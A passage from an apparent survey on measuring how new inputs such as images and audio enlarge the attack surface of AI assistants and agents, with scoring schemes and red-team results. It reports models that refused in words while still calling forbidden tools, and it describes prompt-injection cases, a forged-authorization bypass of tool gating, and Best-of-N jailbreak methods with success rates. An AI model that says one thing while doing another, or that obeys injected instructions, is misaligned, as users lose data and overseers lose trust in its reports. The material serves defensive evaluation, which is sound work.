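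Both counts rest on doubtful assumptions. Counting the model once assumes that a new route to it never helps an attacker, while counting it once per route assumes that each route adds as much as it would if it were the only one. How much a new input enlarges the attack surface depends on how many goals an attacker can achieve only through that input, which engineers have to find out by testing.

Routes can also combine to do more than any of them could do alone. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's attack surface grows "with the product of the additions rather than their sum". Its example is a file reader and an email sender, which are harmless separately but together can leak a file. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists a separate "composition surface" for the dangers that appear only when several tools, servers and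 agents interact. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting tools to a model.)

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an analysis in which an attacker needs both a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. The number of possible pairs is the number of sources multiplied by the number of sinks. An assistant with two untrusted sources (web text and email) and three sinks (sending mail, following links and editing files) has six pairs. Adding images on web pages makes nine, while the same addition to an assistant with only one sink would raise the number from two to three. A new input therefore creates more possible attacks on an assistant that already has many tools.

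The number of source-sink pairs can still overstate the work of defending the system, because a safeguard placed at a sink covers every source, including ones that developers add later. OpenAI has a safeguard like this that detects when the assistant would send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm the transmission or blocks it. Such a check should work the same way whether the malicious instruction arrived in text or in an image.

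### Failures that occur some of the time

Manadhata and Wing compared their metric to the standard formula for risk, in which each possible event contributes its probability times its consequence. For the methods, this gives

$$\sum_{m \in M} p(m)\, r(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that method $m$ has an exploitable vulnerability and $r(m)$ is its damage-effort ratio. The metric's assumption that any method might hide an undiscovered flaw amounts to setting $p$ to 1 throughout. This is sensible caution for an image parser. A parser bug is also a stable thing: it is there until someone fixes it, and a file that triggers it once will usually do so again.

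A model may follow a malicious instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. OpenAI's article describes an email that outside researchers wrote to trick ChatGPT into sending an employee's details to a public address. In testing, the email worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. Developers need to know how often an attack works, but setting $p$ to 1 for a model means only that some attack will sometimes work, which is true of almost any model.

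The attack success rate can differ greatly between systems with identical inventories. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) tested four models on the same 15 user tasks, each combined with the same six injected instructions, for 90 runs per model. All four models had the same tools, two of which (sending email and creating a report) counted as sensitive. The attack succeeded in 68.9% of runs on GPT-4o, 50.0% on GPT-4o mini, 1.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

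In the worked example, web text contributes 5 points with any of these models. Multiplying those points by the measured rate would reduce the contribution to about 3.4 with GPT-4o. With Sonnet 4.6, zero successes in 90 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the contribution could be as high as 0.16. That range applies only to six fixed instructions in text, and an attacker who adapts to the model might do much better.

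Changes much smaller than replacing the model also affect the rate. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for sensitive records and tried to persuade them to make forbidden queries. They varied only the end of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so that it urged caution, encouraged tool use or did neither. Across the three wordings, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 points for the most sensitive.

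*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compared two ways of organizing an agent, with 500 attack cases per model in each. On average, attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent chose its actions one step at a time, and in 79.05% when it first wrote a plan. Further training can presumably raise or lower the rate just as much. These changes leave the entry points as they were, so a developer who tracks only the inventory will not notice them.

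### Privileges that come from tools

A method in a mail server has the privileges of the account it runs under, and an engineer can look them up. A model's process, though, may have almost no privileges of its own. The harm an attacker can do through the model depends on which tools the surrounding software lets it call at that moment.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, base an attack-surface metric on this. They give each tool $t$ a risk value $\rho_t$ of 0 if it only reads or searches, 1 if it makes reversible changes, and 4 if its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders. If $V$ is the set of tools the agent can see at one step, the metric has a plain and a weighted version:

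$$AS(V) = \left|\{t \in V : \rho_t > 0\}\right|, \qquad WAS(V) = \sum_{t \in V} \rho_t$$

An agent with tools to read mail, update a calendar and send messages has a plain score of 2 and a weighted score of 5. Iyer and Babu point out that an agent needs only the mail-reading tool to summarize a message. If the software hides the other two tools during that task, both scores fall to zero.

The weights are again a matter of judgment. Iyer and Babu say they chose 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would already do that. They report the same results with 3 and 5, as long as another parameter changes to compensate. They also acknowledge that rating tools one by one misses the danger of combining them.

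The paper's software shows an agent a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source has authorized its use. On the paper's benchmark, this stopped all injected calls to the high-risk tools. That result follows largely from the design, since an agent cannot call a tool the software withholds. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorization, for example by marking a recipient as confirmed.

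Images make this kind of forgery a practical concern because software may turn a picture of the word "approved" into ordinary text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an instruction hidden in an image should not gain authority because a program has converted it to text, and that converted content should keep a label of its origin. Conversion should not change the metric's effort value either, so a transcript of a stranger's voice should have the same value as other data from a stranger.

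Damage depends on the attacker as well as on the tools. A user who tricks an assistant into sending mail from the user's own account gains very little, yet the worked example gives typed text a damage value of 5. If the damage value for each route counted only the harm that whoever supplies the input could do to someone else, and the user's own tools gave the user no new power, typed text and the sketch canvas would each score 0.33. The scores for web pages and the microphone would not change. This correction would be wrong for a jailbreak that produces dangerous information, because the harm falls on third parties.

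A model's refusal of bad requests in chat does not justify lowering a damage value. Cartagena and Teixeira found runs in which a model declined in words while calling the forbidden tool, including 219 under the cautious system prompt. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced the leakage of personal data, but the models did not attempt fewer of those calls. A limit on tools is therefore a better reason to lower the value than the model's stated intentions.

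### Published scores for AI agents

Several groups have published scores of this sort since 2025, mostly for agents with tools. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings of agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a task. A language model read each folder and listed what the skill could make an agent do. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox.

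Pandey and colleagues define attack surface as the list of capabilities, and distinguish it from risk (how severe the exposure is) and threat (evidence of malicious intent). About 70% of the listings had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, but only 5.4% looked suspicious or malicious. Among the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, four in five showed no sign of bad intent. At least 1,250 listings had an elevated capability but an exposure score of zero, so a count of capabilities and a severity score can give different results even within one study.

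The measurement is noisier than a count of methods in source code. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, the verdict on malicious intent stayed the same only 84% of the time, and most of the changes were among listings that were already suspect. Half the listings appeared able to run shell commands, but the sandbox recorded a shell command for only about one in twelve. In the smaller group that also had a control run, shell commands appeared in every control, so the skill may not have caused them. The capabilities also overlap, because an agent with a shell can use it to read files or reach the network.

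*SkillVetBench* (2026) reduces a skill to a single number. A language model rates five dimensions from 0 to 3, including the sensitivity of the data and the number of people an attack could affect. The dimensions' weights add up to 9, so the weighted sum can reach 27, and dividing it by 2.7 gives a score from 0 to 10. As with Microsoft's quotient for Windows, the score may not show which dimension produced it.

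OWASP takes a different starting point in AIVSS, its scoring system for agents. It begins with a known vulnerability and its rating $B$ under CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10. An assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools, memory and the use of sensors or other context. If $F$ is the sum of the ten factors, $T$ a multiplier for how far exploitation has progressed and $G$ a multiplier for existing defenses, the score is

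$$\left(B + (10 - B)\,\frac{F}{10}\,T\right) G$$

With OWASP's default values of 0.97 for $T$ and 1 for $G$, a parser flaw rated 6.0 in an agent whose factors add up to 5 scores 7.9. If the developer adds a camera and the context factor rises from 0.5 to 1, the score becomes 8.1. Both scores are in the same severity band, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent. It also warns against averaging scores, because they rank priorities and the distances between them have no fixed meaning. The calculation needs a known vulnerability, so it cannot rate a new input in which nobody has found a flaw.

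Hossain and Haldar measure recorded runs of an agent. For each pair of an untrusted source and a later sensitive action, they count the steps between the two, then look for shortcuts through stored data. If an agent saves a malicious instruction in a note at step 6 and opens the note at step 24, the two events are 18 steps apart in time but directly connected through the note. Shortcuts existed for 96.9% of 454 pairs, and counting them reduced the median distance from 23 steps to 12. However, in the two OpenAI models, the size of the shortcut did not reliably predict whether an attack would succeed ($p = 0.088$). Hossain and Haldar therefore treat exposure and exploitability as separate properties.

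These scores differ in what they rate, and none of them is built to show the cost of a new kind of input:

| Score | What it rates | Change if an assistant gains image upload and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and Babu | Tools visible at one step | None |
| Pandey and colleagues; *SkillVetBench* | An installable skill | None, because the skill is the same |
| OWASP's AIVSS | A known vulnerability in an agent | Little or none |
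| Hossain and Haldar | A source and an action in a recorded run | None until the agent reads an image |

The older metric is more useful for this purpose because it at least counts the new parser and the new route. To estimate risk from that count, an engineer would need a value of $p$ for each input, and there is probably no single value for "image" or "sound". *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that typed text was the strongest route against one model and text shown in the video was the strongest against another. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user's files and applications, reports attack success by source separately for each of 20 combinations of model and agent software.

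## Does a larger input space make a model easier to attack?

The scores in the previous section treat a picture and a typed sentence alike once they reach the model, but a picture has many more values that an attacker can change. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker writing a ten-token request chooses ten tokens. A small color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, three per pixel, and an attacker can adjust each one slightly.

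An input's dimension is the number of values it contains. Some researchers argue that high dimension by itself makes a model vulnerable. If they are right, developers could estimate how much a new modality would weaken a model's security by counting the values in each input, before anyone had attacked it.

### Why small changes add up

The argument starts with a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who can change every value by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise those with positive weights by $\varepsilon$ and lower those with negative weights by $\varepsilon$. This moves the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

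A neuron with more inputs has more weights in that sum, but each weight is smaller. Engineers usually set the initial weights of a neuron with $D$ inputs to about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size, so that signals don't grow from layer to layer. The sum is then about $D \times 1/\sqrt{D} = \sqrt{D}$, or 10 for a hundred inputs and 100 for ten thousand.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that the same rule holds for many deep networks. If $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, and $x$ is the input, then for small $\varepsilon$

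$$\text{largest increase in } L \;\approx\; \varepsilon \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \right\|_1 \;\propto\; \varepsilon\sqrt{D}$$

The middle term adds up how sensitive the loss is to each input value. The result is "first-order" because it treats the network as a linear function near the original picture.

The proof applies to a network before any training. The weights must be random and uncorrelated, with an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs. Each neuron must pass on positive signals and block negative ones, and the proof assumes that this blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. For the full result, every input value must also have the same pattern of connections to the output. Ordinary convolutional image classifiers nearly meet these conditions. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's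 input to its output. Today's language models use these connections throughout.

Trained networks behaved similarly in experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged 32-pixel pictures to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds values but no information, and trained a classifier at each size. Sensitivity still grew with $\sqrt{D}$, so 64 times as many values made a network about eight times as sensitive. Training on attacked pictures weakened this effect and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

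### Dictating a language model's output

A language model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, similar to the vectors an encoder makes from a picture. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much output text an attacker could control by altering such vectors.

In each test, Fort chose a random context and a random string of target tokens. A search of up to 300 steps then looked for changes to the first $a$ vectors that would make the model produce exactly that string. Longer strings are harder to force, so Fort recorded $t_{max}$, the length at which half the attacks succeeded, and found that

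$$t_{max} = \kappa\, f\, \frac{a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker can change, and $n$ is the number of contexts, each with its own target, that the same changes must work on. The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate with one fully controlled vector. It is about 128 for Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, so an attacker can dictate about 256 tokens by controlling two vectors and about 64 by controlling half of one.

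To compare models, Fort calculated an attack resistance $\chi$:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

The numerator is the number of bits in one vector, with $p = 16$ bits for each number. The denominator is the number of output bits that vector determines, counting $\log_2 V$ bits for each token chosen from a vocabulary of $V$. $\chi$ is therefore measured in input bits per output bit. The measured values range from 15 to 25 for the Pythia family and from 27 to 49 for the other three models. The range in Fort's abstract, about 16 to 25, describes only the Pythia family.

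| Model | Numbers per vector ($d$) | Tokens dictated per vector ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Longer vectors generally give the attacker more control, but there are large exceptions. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4b have vectors of the same length, yet an attacker can dictate three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4b. Pythia-2.8b has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4b, but an attacker can dictate fewer tokens in it.

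### One token against one vector

Fort also attacked Pythia-70m by replacing tokens, as an attacker who can only enter text would have to do. Controlling one output token took about eight chosen input tokens.

| | One text token | One vector |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits the attacker controls | $\log_2 50{,}304 = 15.6$ | $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ |
| Output tokens dictated | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Output bits dictated | $0.12 \times 15.6 = 1.9$ | $24.2 \times 15.6 = 378$ |
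| Input bits per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

The vector gives the attacker 525 times as many bits and about 200 times as much control, so most of its advantage comes from its size. Per bit, text is 2.6 times as effective as the vector, which Fort attributes to the model being trained on tokens rather than arbitrary vectors. The figure for text may be higher, because Fort's search replaced tokens one at a time and could have missed better combinations.

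Fort concludes that restricting users to tokens is in some sense a powerful defense, since it leaves an attacker few bits to control. A new modality that feeds vectors directly into the model removes that defense. A cascaded system, which converts speech to text first, keeps it for the language model but not for the speech recognizer.

### Reaching the vectors through an encoder

Fort set the model's internal vectors directly and did not limit the size of the changes. Someone who uploads a picture controls only the pixels that go into the encoder. Some combinations of vectors may not correspond to any picture, so Fort's multipliers do not measure how many tokens an attacker can dictate with an uploaded image.

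Encoders let some attacks through. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that small pixel changes, calculated using the encoder alone, altered what several open models wrote about a picture. In one example, a model mistakes a military tank for an ambulance.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses full access to a model to spoil its descriptions of photographs, by changing the photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The attack pushes a picture's internal vectors toward "near-null" directions, which are combinations of numbers that a layer almost erases. Of the three open models tested, Qwen2.5-VL has the largest share of these directions and its descriptions were damaged most, while Gemma 3's were damaged least. Three models are too few to establish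 a link between near-null directions and vulnerability, but the result suggests that vulnerability depends on how a network uses its dimensions as well as how many it has.

Making a model describe an image wrongly is much easier than making it output a hundred exact tokens. A single vector can carry that much text, since *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained individual input vectors from which a language model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens. But it trained those vectors directly, so the result does not show how much text an image could carry through an encoder.

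### Attackers who control part of the input

A new modality often gives an attacker only part of what the model receives. The dishonest supplier controls the invoice but not the user's request. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, studied this situation at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center. They attacked image classifiers while allowing changes to only $k$ of the $D$ input values, chosen at random. The attack success rate, counted by picture, depended almost entirely on one quantity:

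$$\varepsilon\,\frac{k}{D} \ \text{ if } \varepsilon \text{ limits the change to each value,} \qquad \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{k}{D}} \ \text{ if } \varepsilon \text{ limits the overall change}$$

The overall change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An attacker who controls a tenth of the values therefore needs ten times the change per value, or about 3.2 times the overall change, to do as well as one who controls them all. On a standard photo classifier, attack success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. Blocking an attacker from part of the input is therefore weak protection unless that part is nearly all of the input.

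Real attackers would choose which values to change instead of picking them at random, so they might do better than the formula predicts. The formula also compares attackers of one fixed model. Adding an input and retraining the model changes its weights too, so a developer cannot use the formula to calculate how much easier the new input makes the model to attack.

### Pixels that carry no information

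Counting pixels may greatly overstate how much pictures vary. Neighboring pixels tend to be alike, and most random grids of pixels look like static. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated the number of independent directions in which photographs of dogs and churches vary. At 320 by 320 pixels, each photograph has 307,200 values, but the estimates ranged from 12 to 31, depending on the method. The estimates were almost the same at 64 by 64 pixels.

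Haldar and colleagues argue that this makes dimension more worrying. Training pictures teach a classifier how to respond to the few directions in which real pictures vary. Its behavior in all the other directions is arbitrary, and an attacker can exploit it with changes that mean nothing to a person. For two-layer networks, they proved that as the gap between the two dimensions grows, the change needed in any one pixel to fool the classifier shrinks toward zero, while the overall change needed levels off.

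They also added plain gray borders to pictures of handwritten digits. The classifiers became easier to fool, even though the borders contain no information. Classifiers of the dog and church photographs also became easier to fool as resolution increased. On this account, vulnerability depends on the number of unused directions, which a developer cannot determine from file size. Haldar and colleagues suggest that training on attacked pictures helps because it fills in those directions with examples.

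### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of resolution so far in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*. They shrank detailed pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 classifiers with four network designs, with and without defenses. The tasks were to identify vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and the AI program that generated a picture. For each classifier, they found the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

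These are the results for the most robust classifier at each size. The last column is the change per value multiplied by the number of values, and there are 39 times as many values at 400 pixels as at 64.

| Task | Change per value at 64 pixels (millionths) | At 400 pixels (millionths) | Fall in change per value | Rise in total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 667 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.5-fold |
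| Food | 316 | 56.8 | 6-fold | 7-fold |
| AI generators | 71.1 | 3.08 | 23-fold | 1.7-fold |

Larger pictures were easier to attack judging by the change needed per value, but harder judging by the total change. The change per value is the better measure when an attacker must hide the changes from a person. The square-root rule predicts that the total would stay the same and the change per value would fall 39-fold, so these classifiers lost less robustness than predicted. Most of them had trained on attacked pictures, which also weakened the effect of picture size in the work of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

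The size of the effect also depends on the task. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common classifier design, the change per value fell 8-fold on the food task and 132-fold on the AI-generator task, even though the pictures had the same dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger for tasks that rely on weaker visual cues. Forcing a particular wrong answer took, on average, two to four times the squared change needed to force any wrong answer.

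The network's own input size cannot be the whole explanation. One of the four designs uses an encoder from OpenAI's CLIP model that received every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, yet this design still became easier to fool as the original resolution rose.

Some earlier theories held that such attacks are unavoidable in high dimensions because almost every point lies close to a boundary between classes. These theories assume that the pictures in a class are spread widely over the space of possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny and shrinking share of that space. With their figures, one well-known bound on the probability of a successful attack falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. The researchers leave open whether the attacks work because of geometry, the pictures themselves or the design of the networks.

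### Models with several inputs

Unlike higher resolution, which adds more values of the same kind, a new modality adds values of a different kind. The closest experiments come from the same US laboratory, which added near-infrared readings to color satellite images. In *Gumby* (2024), Byler, Bishoff and colleagues conclude that additional inputs "expand the threat space for adversarial attacks" and also change how resilient a model is.

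The number of values in each input was a poor guide to how much a model relied on it. *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2023) measured reliance by swapping one input between pictures and recording how far accuracy fell. Color made up 75% of the values. Aircraft classifiers that combined the inputs at the start relied more on color, while those that processed them separately and joined the results at the end relied more on infrared. In models that labeled areas of land, the separate design relied even less on infrared than the combined one, although this comparison used only one model of each design. Blur, noise and simulated weather did more damage when they affected the input a model relied on. These results suggest that the effect of tampering with one modality depends on how the developer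 connected it, although the study tested natural faults and not attacks.

A second input could in principle help the defender, because an attacker who alters one image may leave a conflicting one untouched, but models do not automatically benefit from this. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) fooled a model that combined visible-light and thermal images by attacking only one of the two sensors. In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tampered with training data instead, and found that models with and without infrared were both vulnerable, however they combined their inputs.

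The method in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) trains a model to counter an altered input by using the agreement among the untouched ones. This requires inputs that describe the same thing, which an assistant's inputs often don't. For example, a request to enter an invoice total contains no information that could be used to check the invoice.

### Dimension as a measure of cost

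Shrinking pictures reduces the number of input values, but it can worsen a model's balance of accuracy and robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found this with 256-pixel photographs, where models trained on attacked pictures did better on the full-size versions than on the shrunken ones. The extra pixels contained useful information, which a count of values doesn't distinguish from the gray borders.

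Many attacks on assistants also have little to do with dimension. The supplier's pale line of text works because the assistant reads it, so the attacker doesn't need fine control over pixels. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), analogy riddles presented as pictures succeeded less often than the same type of riddle in text on every model tested, even though a picture contains far more values.

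Higher dimension is therefore a reason to expect that a model will be easier to attack, but it doesn't measure how much easier. Two language models with equal dimensions differed threefold in how much an attacker could control, and two tasks with equal dimensions differed more than tenfold in how much robustness was lost. Dimension is still useful for planning tests. If a native multimodal model accepts pictures or sound, a developer should include attacks that search over the raw values, because testers who only type, or only photograph written instructions, will not find them.

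## How should the added exposure be tested?

After running a set of attacks, a developer has to estimate from the results how much risk the new input adds. Researchers usually make one batch of attacks in text and another with images, then compare the success rates. This shows which input is weaker, but not how much risk accepting images would add, because an attacker who can send images can still send text.

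Added exposure is a better measure of how much a new input enlarges the attack surface. It is the share of attacker goals that can be reached with the new input but not without it, given the same total number of attempts. Testers can estimate it from ordinary attack results if they record which goals they reached through each input and make a fair number of attempts with text.

### Goals that only images reach

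Suppose a tester has 100 attack goals and tries each one ten times with text and ten times with images. The text attempts achieve 20 of the goals, and the image attempts achieve 18, including ten that the text attempts missed.

| | Images succeed | Images fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text succeeds | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Text fails | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

An attacker who can use both text and images reaches 30 goals, ten more than with text alone, even though images look slightly safer on average because their success rate is two points lower. The two-point gap is the 12 goals that only text reached minus the 10 that only images reached. It would be the same if those numbers were 2 and 0, or 20 and 18, so rates of 20% and 18% are compatible with anything from no new goals to 18.

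The attacker with both inputs also made 20 attempts at each goal, twice as many as the attacker who only typed. Some of the ten new goals may have fallen because of the extra tries. To find out, the tester gives text a second round of ten attempts. If that round reaches six new goals, only four of the ten are owed to the image input, and the added exposure is 4%. If $T_k$ is the set of goals that text reaches in $k$ attempts each, $I_k$ the set that images reach, and $n$ the number of goals, the estimate is

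$$\text{added exposure} \approx \frac{|T_k \cup I_k| - |T_{2k}|}{n} = \frac{30 - 26}{100}$$

The second round of text is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. If images worked exactly like text, and each round of attempts had a 20% chance of reaching any given goal, images would reach about 16 of the 80 goals that text missed. A tester without a control would count these as added exposure. A second round of text would also reach about 16, so subtracting its result from the image result correctly gives an added exposure of about zero.

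The subtraction can also mislead. If the six goals reached with text are among the ten reached with images, then the tester failed to reach the other four with text in 20 attempts. If the six are different goals, the ten may be goals that text would never reach, in which case 4% is too low. The tester may also have reached some of the ten with images by luck. The tester can distinguish these cases only by repeating all the rounds and checking whether images work on the same goals each time.

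### A paired test of 363 scenarios

A paired test tries the same attacker goal through two inputs and keeps everything else the same. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in English and Mexican Spanish on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Its 363 scenarios come from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025). Twenty-six experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, wrote them: 167 about illegal activities, 128 about unethical behavior and 68 about disinformation. Each scenario has a text version and a version that adds an image, and both use the same strategy, such as role-play or persuasion.

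Each model answered each version once in each language, which gave 5,808 responses. Nine people then rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5, for a total of 52,272 ratings, without knowing which model wrote it or whether the prompt included an image. Any rating above 1 counted as a success for the attacker.

The overall success rate was 26.0% with text only and 24.4% with images. The rates for each model were:

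| Model | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

The statistical analysis found no reliable overall effect of adding an image, but results differed between models. Pixtral Large did clearly worse with text only, while GPT-5 did slightly worse with images in both languages.

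The rankings also change with language. With English text alone, Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most resistant. With Spanish text alone, Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable and GPT-5 the most resistant. When an image was added to the Spanish text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again more resistant than GPT-5.

Different people rated the answers in each language, so some of the change may come from the raters. Ford and colleagues argue that if the Spanish-speaking raters had simply been more lenient, all four models' rates would have fallen together. That rules out uniform leniency, but the two groups may still have disagreed about a kind of answer that one model gives often.

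The English ratings are probably not new evidence either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reported 34,848 ratings of the same four models on the same prompts, or 12 per response. The bilingual study had 12 English-speaking raters available and kept nine to match the Spanish-speaking group, so the two sets of ratings probably overlap.

### Why language might matter

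Ford and colleagues conclude that worded attacks and visual attacks exploit separate weaknesses. In English, role-play had 3.2 times the odds of success of a baseline strategy that adds noise or distractions, but only 1.5 times in Spanish. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The advantage of harmful pictures over text embedded in an image instead grew, from 1.4 times the odds in English to 2.2 times in Spanish. The researchers' explanation is that developers train models to refuse mainly with feedback on English answers, which ties the models' sensitivity to rhetorical tricks to English, while pictures depend less on language.

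The evidence for this is thin. Both comparisons measure one kind of attack against another, so they don't show that visual attacks became stronger in absolute terms. Success with images was lower in Spanish than in English for every model except Qwen Omni. The explanation also seems backwards, because if training had taught models to recognize role-play tricks mainly in English, the tricks should work better in Spanish. Translation may instead have weakened the wording, which the researchers could not fully rule out for particular strategies.

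### What the pairs can and cannot show

Pairing matters because scenarios differ so much in difficulty. By the study's estimates, if one scenario has a 25% chance of success, a scenario one standard deviation easier would succeed about 66% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder about 6%. Two unrelated sets of requests could easily differ by more than any effect of images. The study's text and image versions share the same goals and strategies, so their similar averages cannot come from one side having easier requests.

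The published rates still don't measure added exposure. They appear to count individual ratings rather than goals achieved. If one rater scores an answer 2 and the other eight score it 1, the answer contributes one success and eight failures. A rate of 24.4% therefore doesn't mean that attackers achieved 24.4% of their goals with images. The paper also doesn't report how many scenarios failed in text but succeeded with an image.

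Ford and colleagues say their ratings and analysis scripts are public. If the files label each rating with its scenario, model, language and modality, anyone can count those scenarios. The count would still lack a control, because each model answered each text version only once per language. The Spanish text could serve as a rough substitute. A researcher could compare two text attempts at each goal, English then Spanish, with English text followed by an English image. But switching languages is a bigger change than trying again, and different people rated the answers.

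The study may also understate what images can do. In 211 of the 363 scenarios, the image was harmless and the harmful request was in the text, so only the other 152 used the image to deliver the attack. The red teamers also used the same strategy in both versions, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out strategies that work only with images. Those strategies are the most likely source of added exposure.

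An average over both inputs can also hide a large change in one of them. On the English prompts, attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 18.1% against its successor, GPT-5. With text only, the rate fell from 30.1% to 17.7%. With images, it rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. (The paper gives GPT-5's overall rate as 14.7% in this comparison, but that figure includes the Spanish results, which GPT-4o does not have.)

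### Trying again and again

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much a persistent attacker can achieve through each type of input. Their algorithm makes random changes to a harmful request and submits new versions until the model complies or the attempts run out. For text, it scrambles letters and changes capitalization. For images, it writes the request in a picture and varies the font, size and background. For audio, it alters the speed, pitch and background noise of a recording. They tested the same 159 requests with all three types of input.

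The models are now two years old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. When asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests. With altered text, the attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Image attacks consistently succeeded less often than text attacks on the same model. Against GPT-4o, for example, 7,200 attempts per request succeeded on 56% of requests with images and 87% with text. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate was about ten percentage points higher with audio than with text. These averages do not show how many requests succeeded with images or audio but not with text.

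The success rate grew in a regular way. If $S$ is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ attempts, then approximately

$$-\log S = a N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the input. This relationship is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts divides $-\log S$ by the same amount. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two text results above give a $b$ of about 0.28, and the formula then predicts 62% after 1,000 attempts. Equal, independent chances on every attempt would have meant more than 99%.

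Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000. The forecasts missed by an average of 2.5 percentage points for audio, 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images, or 4.6 overall. They were consistently too low for models with high final rates. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning that a low rate in a short test will rise. But an error of this size could hide the added exposure in the example of 100 goals, which was only four points. A forecast of the total also cannot identify which goals attacks will achieve.

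An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. When the researchers resubmitted a version that had succeeded, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Calling a goal "reachable" is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is stated.

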